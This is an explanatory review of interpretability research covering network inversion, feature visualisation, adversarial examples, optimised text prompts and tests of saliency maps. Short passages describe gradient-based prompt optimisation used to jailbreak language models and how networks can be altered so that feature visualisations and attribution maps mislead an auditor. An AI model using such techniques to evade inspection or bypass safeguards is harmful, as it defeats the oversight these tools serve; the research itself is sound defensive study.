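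In *Inversion of multilayer nets* (1989), Linden and Kindermann developed the method for any continuous multilayer network. They minimised the squared difference between the output and a target, and noted that the answer isn't unique and depends on the starting point. In the small network, a search for an output of 6 ends at about (4.2, 0.6) if it starts at (4, 0), and at about (1, 2) if it starts at (0, 1).

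They also tried it on networks that recognised handwritten digits. According to Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, the networks recognised new digits well but often failed to reject random patterns. Linden (1992), in *Re: Network Inversion*, a post to an internet newsgroup, wrote that inversion easily produces counterexamples very close to the boundary between two classes. A person could label these correctly and add them to the training data. So by the early 1990s, researchers knew that an input could get the desired output without looking like what it was supposed to show.

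By 1995, a neural network simulator from Stuttgart included the method. *The Algorithm* (1995), a page of its manual, describes the same loop of forward and backward passes as in training, "with the difference that no weights are adjusted". Because several inputs can give the same output, the simulator also let users specify a pattern that the generated input should stay close to.

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the search to a large image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a blank image, penalised its squared length during the search, and added the average training image to the result. The pictures were recognisable, but each combined several aspects of its class, so they looked more like collages than photographs.

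In *Understanding deep image representations by inverting them* (2014), Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi inverted a representation by searching for an image that reproduced all of one layer's activations for a given photograph, instead of maximising one score. Earlier searches had often produced noise. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, list the paper among those that made generated images more realistic by adding priors, which are assumptions about what an input should look like.

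Google's 2015 post *Inceptionism* used generated images to check whether a network had learned the right features. A network should learn, for example, that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and that its colour doesn't matter. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that the generated dumbbells had muscular arms attached, and suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

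This is still a good example of what these pictures can do, because few people would have thought to look for arms. However, Mordvintsev and colleagues only said "maybe", and they didn't report testing the network on photographs of dumbbells alone. The picture doesn't show whether the arms are essential to the classification or only raise the score slightly in a network that recognises bare dumbbells well.

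The same post introduced what became DeepDream, which starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. Lower layers produced strokes and simple patterns, while higher layers produced whole objects. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more like one at each step, and a network trained mostly on images of animals filled the sky with animals. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) reports that the released code gave rise to a small art movement. Mordvintsev and colleagues also repeated the process from random noise, zooming in after each round. The zooming and the choice of layer helped shape these pictures, so they overstated the network's role in describing the results as "purely the result of the neural network".

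### Noise without a prior, pictures with one

Without any prior, the search tends to find noise. Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" score of a standard classifier and got a fine-grained pattern that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would recognise as one. Photographs are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of pixels, so a search that isn't steered towards them will nearly always end on an image that doesn't look like one.

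Newer networks have the same problem. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) generated inputs for five classifiers of handwritten digits. For two vision transformers (image networks that use attention), they started from random images and used the Jacobian to solve for images that would produce the desired output. For three simpler networks, they worked backwards from the output, undoing one layer at a time. Every image they show got a probability of at least 0.9 for the target digit and at most 0.1 for each other digit. The images for a one-layer network looked a little like digits, but the rest looked random, including those for a transformer with 99.8 percent accuracy.

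The layer-by-layer method produces some of this randomness itself, because it deliberately adds random changes to a layer's input that cancel out in the layer's weighted sums. In the small network, for example, adding (1, 2) to the hidden activations leaves the output unchanged, because 2·1 − 2 = 0. The activations (4, 2) from the input (3, 1) become (5, 4), which correspond to the input (4.5, 0.5), and the output is still 6. Rossen had the idea of adding such changes in 1990, in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, but wanted to use them to choose an input that suited a particular application, whereas Pattichis and colleagues use them to add noise. An earlier method by two of the same researchers started from training images and returned images close to them. These experiments therefore show that noise-like inputs exist and are easy to find, but not that a digit classifier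 responds mainly to noise.

Researchers have tried many priors to get recognisable pictures. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at each step. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. These priors mostly affect small patches, so an image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local clues such as shiny green skin, but the search would produce scattered pieces even if the network had learned the whole shape, because changing individual pixels makes it easier to add another patch than to draw one coherent object.

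In 2016, Nguyen and several others replaced handmade priors with a learned one. They trained a second network, a generator G, to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search then changes the list h instead of the pixels, to maximise

a(G(h)) − λ · R(h).

Each backward pass goes through the classifier and then through the generator, and one step can change many pixels in a coordinated way. The resulting pictures had more natural colours and more coherent shapes than earlier ones. They were also similar to the nine real photographs that activated each unit most, so they lacked variety. A later version added random noise at every step and used

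change in h = ε1 · gradient of log p(class given h) + ε2 · gradient of log p(h) + noise.

The ε1 term, which depends on the classifier, moves the image towards the chosen class, while the ε2 term, which depends on the prior, moves it towards realistic images in general. If ε2 is too small, the search may drift back towards unrealistic images, but if it is large, much of what makes the picture convincing may not come from the classifier.

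Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that, with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a visible feature comes from the prior, the network or both. They have some evidence that the network has a large influence. They trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order, and the generated pictures had the same wrong colours, although the generator had learned from normal photographs. This is a controlled test, because they knew beforehand what the classifier had learned. But it only tests colour, and a generator may be less flexible about objects. If nearly all of a generator's training photographs of dumbbells included arms, it might draw arms even for a classifier that ignored them. Google's dumbbell pictures used a weaker prior, which makes it more likely that the arms came from the classifier.

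*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) claims that optimisation separates the things that cause an activation from things that merely accompany them. This is true only of things the search adds because they raise the activation. If a unit is active for a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph which of the two it responds to. If a search for inputs that activate the unit adds only a bird, that suggests the unit responds to the bird. But a generator may also add a branch because its training photographs of birds usually had one, even if the branch doesn't raise the activation.

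### Adversarial examples

If the search starts from a photograph and may change each pixel only slightly, it produces an adversarial example. The search follows the same gradient as before, but a strict limit on the size of the change replaces the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues mention a picture of a school bus that a network labelled "ostrich" after a barely visible change.

Such small changes work because there are so many pixels. If every input number changes by at most ε, the most that the score can rise, as far as the gradient predicts, is

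ε × sum of the sizes of all the derivatives.

In the small network at (3, 1), with ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4. For an image with 150,000 numbers and an average derivative of 0.01, changing each number by 0.01 would give 0.01 × 150,000 × 0.01 = 15. That could easily change the label, although nobody would notice such a small change in each pixel.

Noisy images and adversarial examples are valid results of the search, not failures, because the network does give them high scores. Adding a prior steers the search towards natural-looking images that also score highly. These are often more useful, but they hide the fact that the network responds to patterns that people can't see.

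A common defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to give them their original labels. Researchers have found that searches on classifiers trained this way produce more recognisable images, even with little or no prior. A plausible reason is that faint, scattered changes no longer raise the score much, so the search has to make larger, more organised ones. Their recognisable features are less likely to come from the prior, but the images only show what the adversarially trained classifier responds to. An ordinary classifier may rely on different patterns, even if it labels most photographs the same way.

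Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, propose a related method for ordinary classifiers, which searches for images whose label stays the same after small disturbances. A classifier usually keeps its answer when a training image is slightly disturbed, but not when a random-looking image is, so the search should favour images that resemble the training data.

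### Many inputs for one output

A single picture can also mislead because a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit that responded to both human and lion faces. Starting from different random images often doesn't reveal the other kinds, because the searches tend to converge on similar results.

Suhail, Tang and Sethi instead train a generator to produce a wide range of images for each class. Training it only to get the right label leads to mode collapse, where it produces nearly the same image every time. They therefore minimise a sum of four terms:

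α·(label error) + β·(mismatch in probabilities) + γ·(similarity between images) + δ·(overlap between features).

The label error is large when the classifier gives the wrong label. The mismatch compares the classifier's probabilities with a list of probabilities that the generator received as instructions. The last two terms are large when the images in a batch produce similar activations near the end of the classifier, so minimising them makes the images more varied.

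They tested this on small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and simple photographs. The networks gave more than 95 percent of the analysed images the intended label, but the images were unlike anything in the training data. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025), Suhail and Sethi changed the instructions to require complete certainty in one class, and the classifiers labelled the resulting images with near-complete certainty.

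The variety in these images is hard to interpret. With one setting of the loss, the images for each class fell into two groups, and giving more weight to the similarity term produced more groups. The number of groups therefore depends partly on the loss, so we can't treat it as the number of things the classifier associates with a class. Suhail, Tang and Sethi also found that generated images activated different internal features from training images of the same class. An image can evidently get the right label through unusual internal features, and such an image may reveal little about how the classifier handles ordinary photographs.

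Suhail, Tang and Sethi put the images to practical use by retraining classifiers with an extra "garbage" class, which they filled with newly generated images after each round of training. The retrained classifiers put most images from an unfamiliar dataset into this class. They were also less confident about every unfamiliar image they misclassified than about any familiar one.

### Searching for text

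Text is harder to search than images because it consists of separate tokens. A program can make a pixel 1 percent brighter, but no word lies 1 percent of the way from "cat" to "dog".

One solution is to search for soft tokens, which are vectors that needn't belong to any word. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that using soft tokens lets the search cover the entire continuous space of token vectors. Gradient ascent then works as it does for images, but the result may not correspond to any readable text.

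The alternative is to keep real tokens and use the gradient to decide which ones to swap. If g is the gradient of the target activation with respect to the vector of one token, replacing that token changes the activation by roughly

g · (new vector − old vector).

Suppose g is (2, −1) and the current token's vector is (0, 1). A token with the vector (1, 1) should raise the activation by 2, and one with the vector (1, 0) should raise it by 3. A swap is a large change to the vector, so these predictions can be badly wrong. The program therefore runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps the best.

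*AutoPrompt* (2020) used swaps of this kind to find trigger tokens that made BERT better at tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment. According to *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), the usual purpose now is to jailbreak models, that is, to make them produce output their developers trained them to avoid.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method from 2023, can also target a chosen neuron. *ContextBench* (2025) reports that it is effective at bringing out behaviour that a model doesn't normally display, but does nothing to keep the text fluent. Methods that rewrite prompts in ordinary language produce fluent text but can't directly target an internal activation. *ContextBench* offers a standard way to evaluate methods that attempt both fluency and direct targeting. It also suggests targeting features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break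 activations down into components. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, whereas a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

Fluency affects what an optimised prompt can show about a model, as well as how easy the prompt is to read. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* cites a 2023 study by Kervadec and colleagues, which compared optimised prompts with ordinary ones in two OPT models and found that the optimised prompts tended to activate different pathways. A string of gibberish that strongly activates a feature is therefore weak evidence about when the feature is active in normal use. The study covered only two models, both much older than current ones, but its result agrees with what Suhail, Tang and Sethi found in image classifiers.

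### Following up on a picture

Some of the best results from these searches come from researchers who tested what a generated image suggested. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The generated images revealed an association nobody had been looking for, and the edited photograph confirmed that it affected a real caption. Measuring how often the network makes this mistake would take many edited photographs.

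In another case, they generated videos for a network that recognised activities such as basketball. The frames appeared unrelated, which suggested the network ignored their order. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top labels stayed much the same. This is stronger evidence than the generated videos because it concerns the kind of input the network was built for. A similar test for the dumbbells would be to remove the arms from real photographs and see how much the score falls.

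Even a large collection of generated inputs can leave out something important. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* instead computes a region guaranteed to contain every input that leads to a specified set of outputs, though the region may also include inputs that don't. One use of this method is to identify safe regions for a control system, where a single overlooked input could matter more than any number of typical examples.

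## Controlled tests of attribution maps

An edge detector marks the places in an image where the brightness changes sharply. It doesn't use a neural network or any training data, so its output can't show how a classifier works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared edge-detector pictures with saliency maps of the same photographs and found that some looked strikingly similar. If the photograph shows a bird, both pictures can highlight the bird's outline, so anyone who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will find either one convincing.

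A map that looks wrong is no easier to judge. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) points out that people can always blame the network for an unreasonable map, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. Controlled tests avoid this problem by changing the network, the image or the training data in a way that should have a predictable effect on the map.

### Randomising the network

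Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input until no trained weights were left. A network stores everything it has learned in its weights, so a map that reflects this learning should change when they are randomised. The largest network they tested was Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and they randomised it in 17 stages.

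A second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same map for this network as for a normally trained one, the map can't explain how the normal network connects images with labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their signed scores lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but people could still make out the bird after several more stages. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply gradients by the input. For a handwritten digit on a background of zeros, for example, even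 a random gradient produces a map in the shape of the digit.

The small network from the earlier sections, y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), shows how guided backpropagation can fail. Suppose we replace the output weights, 2 and −1, with 5 and −4. At (3, 1), the output rises from 6 to 12 and the gradient changes from (1, 3) to (1, 9). Guided backpropagation gives (2, 2) before the change and (5, 5) after it. Software usually rescales a heat map before drawing it, so the two maps would look identical.

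Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the guided-backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random, so the method's failure was less complete than it first appeared. But in Sixt and colleagues' own experiments, randomising the last layer, which determines the final prediction, still did not change the maps.

### Why some maps hardly depend on the later layers

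Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately copies the input image in a simple random network. The network has one layer of many random filters, each applied to small patches of the image, followed by an output layer with random weights. For each patch, the copying works like this:

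1. ReLU blocks every filter that gives a negative sum on the patch. The remaining filters all resemble the patch at least slightly.
2. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals from the output layer, so it adds filters together but never subtracts them.
3. The random differences between the filters cancel out, and what they have in common is the patch.

The resulting picture is the same for every class. An ordinary gradient subtracts about half of the filters in step 2, so the resemblance to the patch cancels out too, leaving noise.

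Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a random network of 256 filters, where only guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture of a cat. DeconvNet gave noise until they added max pooling, which helped because the recorded pooling locations contain information about the image.

The proof doesn't cover trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters block some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. This argument is less rigorous than the proof, but their experiments support it. They altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided-backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly did.

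Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for similar behaviour in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A popular version of LRP passes back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by a table of non-negative numbers at each layer. Multiplying by many such tables makes different starting points converge. Suppose every layer's table has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and we start with (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog":

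| Layers passed | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) |

After rescaling, the last two would look almost the same on a heat map. On 200 images, Sixt and colleagues compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical maps. The methods with this problem scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

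The LRP rule from the section on gradients doesn't have this problem, because it keeps negative contributions and is nearly the same as gradient times input. DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input, also passed.

Sixt and colleagues conclude that the failing methods do not faithfully explain a network's decision. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the maps more favourably, as showing which input information the network used rather than how important it was. Even on that interpretation, a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" does not explain why the network chose one over the other.

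### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the usual similarity measure is close to its minimum when two maps are unrelated, so a map of random numbers would pass the randomisation test with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may be partly why they do well on the test.

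Binder and colleagues also object to randomising only the top layers. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. They also randomised single layers in a network with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer, and its scores for the 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated with the originals. A faithful map shouldn't change much in that case.

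Several of these researchers, including Binder, helped invent LRP, which does badly on the test, so they have an interest in the outcome. But their result about noise is a proof that anyone can check. Their objection to partial randomisation is also sound, although it doesn't apply to a map that stays the same when every weight is random.

The choice of images also matters. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that a picture of a single digit contains nothing else to highlight. Maps for a trained network and a random one could both highlight the digit, and we would learn nothing about the method from that.

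Researchers still use the test, and it can be useful for answering a narrow question. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) look rather like the output of an edge detector, so the study checked whether they came from the image alone. With all the weights randomised, the average overlap between the new highlighted regions and the original ones was only 0.042, where 1 means complete overlap. By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one of its own methods, SplitLRP, ranked pixels almost exactly the same way after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised.

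*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing any finding about a trained network with what the same method finds in a random one, much as a medical trial compares a drug with a placebo. The paper calls this "a low bar" because an explanation should also help people predict and change what the network does.

### Removing what a map highlights

If a map shows which parts of an image matter to a classifier, covering those parts should lower the classifier's confidence quickly. A deletion test covers the image step by step, starting with the parts the map ranks highest, and records the confidence at each step. The method's score is the area under the confidence curve, and a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better.

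In the small network at (3, 1), the output is 6. Setting x1 to 0 lowers it to 2, setting x2 to 0 lowers it to 3, and setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Ranking x1 first therefore gives the better deletion score. The gradient, (1, 3), ranks x2 first and scores worse, even though it gives the exact effect of small changes, because a deletion test only measures how well a map predicts the effect of removing inputs.

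What replaces the missing parts also matters, since an unfamiliar-looking image can lower the network's confidence by itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. They tested seven kinds of map on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one.

The network is a transformer, which divides each image into patches and combines them using attention. This allowed two ways of removing patches. One was to replace them with a fixed value, such as a black darker than anything in the scans. The other was attention masking, which leaves the image unchanged but stops the network from using the chosen patches. The table gives the deletion scores for a random order of patches and for three of the methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients,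 and gradient attention rollout combines gradients with the attention in every layer.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM is barely better than a random order, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM is far better than random and HiResCAM is clearly better. Someone who had only tried black masking could reasonably have concluded that none of these maps work.

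Grad-CAM's own score hardly varies between the columns, while the random score varies a lot. Black patches apparently do so much damage that it makes little difference where they go. Poolpol and colleagues therefore consider attention masking the most principled choice, which seems right for this network, but it only works for networks that have attention. The study also covers only one task and one network, which classified just 57 percent of the test scans correctly.

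The maps' appearance was a poor guide to these scores. For a malignant case, all the maps made for a specific class highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed substantially, so a doctor who judged the maps by whether they marked the lesion would have missed the difference.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2018. Their benchmark removes the highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with blanks, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. Poolpol and colleagues report that several attribution methods performed about as well as a random ranking on this benchmark. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random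 ranking.

These results are discouraging, but the benchmark tests a new network, not the one the maps describe. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their ears, and a map correctly highlights the ears. If we remove the ears from every picture, a new network can learn to use noses instead and be just as accurate, so the map would get a bad score even though it was correct.

Replacing removed pixels with a fixed value can also have misleading effects. A later method, ROAD, fills the gaps with more natural values and doesn't need retraining.

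Removal and randomisation tests can give opposite results for the same method. Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with a blurred copy and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is probably because many test photographs contain one main object. A map of outlines will usually rank the object above the background, and covering the object lowers the classifier's confidence whether or not the map depends on the chosen class.

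Some recent methods search directly for regions that score well. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into regions, tries many combinations and keeps those that best preserve the network's answer when everything else is covered. In one example, this raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. The regions found this way are enough to produce the answer under that kind of covering, but the insertion score is no longer an independent check, because the search has optimised nearly the same quantity. The search could also exploit the network's odd reactions to covered images, just as a search for "bell pepper" can end in noise.

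### Planting a cue

The most direct test is to train a network on a task that requires it to use a known part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99 percent accuracy. A correct map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, even when both networks receive the same picture.

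The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object. They did so again when Yona and Greenfeld put photographs of two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained a network to label the pair according to one of the photographs. Before this training, the maps highlighted both photographs.

Guided backpropagation may have passed this test and failed others because the tests made different comparisons. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks trained for different tasks, whereas Sixt and colleagues compared different classes within one network. If a network's early layers learn to filter out rectangles, the map, a partial copy of the image, will have no rectangle in it. Guided backpropagation could therefore reveal what the early layers ignore without showing why the network preferred "cat" to "dog". This fits with Nie and colleagues' finding that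 the trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the image appear in the map.

Yona and Greenfeld mostly judged example maps by eye, and they knew what to look for. In practice, people often use maps to look for a spurious cue they don't yet know about, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. This is harder for two reasons. A map shows where the scores are high but not which property of that place matters, so a bright patch on a dog could be due to its shape, colour or texture. Some cues also have no particular location. If every image from one hospital is slightly blurred, a network could learn to recognise the blur, and the map might highlight the whole image or just its edges. Someone who already suspected the blur could test for it by blurring other images, but they probably wouldn't think of it from the map alone.

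### Changing the map but not the prediction

A small change to the input can change an attribution map without changing the prediction. In the small network, the inputs (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2) both give an output of 7.8, but the gradient is (1, 3) at the first and (2, 2) at the second.

In image classifiers, a search can adjust the pixels to bring the attribution map closer to a chosen target, while keeping the prediction the same and the changes too small to notice. Poolpol and colleagues cite two studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, which found that such changes can alter saliency maps.

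An even simpler change is to add the same constant to every input and adjust the network to compensate. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), Kindermans and colleagues found that some methods give different maps after such a shift. For example, adding 1 to each input of the small network turns (3, 1) into (4, 2). The network then has to subtract 2 inside the first ReLU to give the same outputs. The gradient is still (1, 3), but gradient times input changes from (3, 3) to (4, 6).

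Someone who controls the network can also manipulate its attributions. Sixt and colleagues mention a study that changed Grad-CAM's maps arbitrarily by slightly modifying a network, and another that built a classifier whose bias didn't show up in SHAP scores. A company could therefore show an auditor reassuring maps of a biased system.

Only some of these cases count against the method. In the first example, both gradients are correct, and the network responds differently at the two inputs. A map that changes suddenly can accurately describe a network whose response changes suddenly, though few people would find such a map useful. The shifted input does count against the method, because the network's behaviour is exactly the same and only the way the numbers are stored has changed.

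### Training for more stable maps

If unstable maps come from unstable gradients, training a smoother network might help. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that for a single unit with a smooth activation function,

change in gradient ≤ (largest curvature) × (length of weight vector)² × (change in input).

They then compared three kinds of training on three sets of images: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added layer that blurs the activations inside the network. Adversarial training made the maps more stable when they added noise to an image, and blurring improved this further.

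Adversarial training, however, made the maps less stable relative to the network's output. A map is unstable in this sense if it changes a lot while the network's scores change little. Blurring only partly reversed this effect, and the ordinary networks still had the most stable maps in all six main comparisons.

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, where higher scores are better:

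| Images and method | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Clothing, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Small photographs, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Small photographs, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Larger photographs, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Larger photographs, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

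Between the first column and the last, faithfulness rose in five cases and fell in one. This suggests that stability and faithfulness can improve together, but some of the differences are tiny. Each column also describes different networks, which may respond differently to having pixels replaced, and a clearer map of a new network doesn't explain what the old one was doing. The new networks were also less accurate. On the larger photographs, accuracy fell from 96.3 percent with ordinary training to 66.6 percent with adversarial training and blurring.

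Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps for clothing and small photographs. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.14 for the blurred ones, even though the blurred networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on these images. The students were rating individual predictions, not overall accuracy, but the result is still a good reason not to use trust to measure whether a map is correct.

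An edge detector would be more stable than all of these methods when the network changes, because its output doesn't depend on the network. Random numbers pass the randomisation test, and a map of outlines can do well when we remove parts of a photograph with one main object. Since some worthless map can pass each of these tests, passing is weak evidence that a method works. A failure can be much more informative. If a map stays the same when the network's prediction changes completely, it can't explain that prediction, however good it looks. But a failure only counts against the map if the test is sound, and HiResCAM's score with black masking shows how easily a bad test can make a useful map look worthless.

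## Feature visualisation put to the test: altered networks and human experiments

Generated images, like attribution maps, have no correct answer to check them against. Researchers have instead altered networks so that they knew what a unit did and could see whether its picture was misleading. They have also asked people to use the pictures to predict how a unit will respond.

### Networks built to mislead

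Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network with a unit that responds to feathers in photographs, although the usual search for an image that activates it produces a donut. They started with Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier also called GoogLeNet, which already had a feather unit, F, and a donut unit, D. They then trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image, and added three units. In simplified form, these compute

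B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a generated image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The search starts from random noise, which E also tells apart from a photograph, so the gradient leads towards a donut from the first step.

Geirhos and colleagues copied this circuit for every output unit, which let them shuffle the pictures for the whole layer or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because E was correct about 99.5 percent of the time.

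Their other method doesn't need a classifier. Generated images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range they had seen for photographs. The same can be done to the small network from the earlier sections, y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). If its ordinary inputs never contain a number above 10, adding 100·ReLU(x2 − 10) to the output makes no difference for them, but the best input of length 20 changes from about (14.1, 14.1) to about (0.4, 20). Anyone who saw only that input would think x1 hardly mattered. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, this method made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

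A company could use such tricks to hide something from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may rarely be plausible. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) points out that anyone who inspects the network's structure can easily find the extra parts. Its method instead fine-tunes the existing weights, using one loss term to produce the false picture and another to preserve the internal activations.

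Comparing generated images with real photographs isn't a complete safeguard either. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes a way to change both a unit's generated images and its most activating photographs at the same time. *Gradient Slingshots* objects that this method preserves only the network's accuracy, so the fine-tuning may have changed what the unit does. If so, the new pictures could correctly show what the unit now responds to.

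The altered networks prove that feature visualisations can be badly wrong while a network's behaviour looks normal, but they don't show that visualisations of unaltered networks are wrong.

### How ordinary networks process generated images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether, in an unaltered Inception-V1, a generated image activates the same units as the photographs it is supposed to explain. They used the output units because everyone agrees what those are for. If an image generated for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

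They measured this with a rank correlation between activations, rescaled so that 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, the generated images scored close to 0. In the middle of the network, for example, a generated image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity increased only in the last third.

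This agrees with the finding, in the section on generated images, that such pictures activated different internal features from training images of the same class. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a little too strong, because photographs of aeroplanes share the sky as well as wings, so a picture showing only wings would score lower even if only the wings mattered. I doubt that missing backgrounds could explain a score near zero in layers that respond to parts of objects, but the test can't rule it out. The test also covers only one network and one way of generating images.

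### What the highest activation leaves open

At best, the search returns the input that activates a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how little this reveals about the unit's response to other inputs. They treat the unit as a function from images to activations between 0 and 1. The user sees the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, knows what class of function the unit belongs to, and can use any rule to predict its activation for a new image.

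One rule is always to guess halfway between the highest and lowest values. The theorem says that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any function in the class, there is another function in the class that has the same pictures and for which the rule's error on some input is at least

(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2.

No rule can be guaranteed even to tell whether the activation will be closer to its highest or lowest value. Both results hold for neural networks in general, for networks trained to fit data, and for functions that only increase.

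For example, suppose a function of one number rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It might rise slowly to 0.01 at x = 0.99 and then steeply to 1, or steeply to 0.99 at x = 0.01 and then slowly to 1. The pictures are the same in both cases, but at x = 0.5 the first function is about 0.005 and the second about 0.995.

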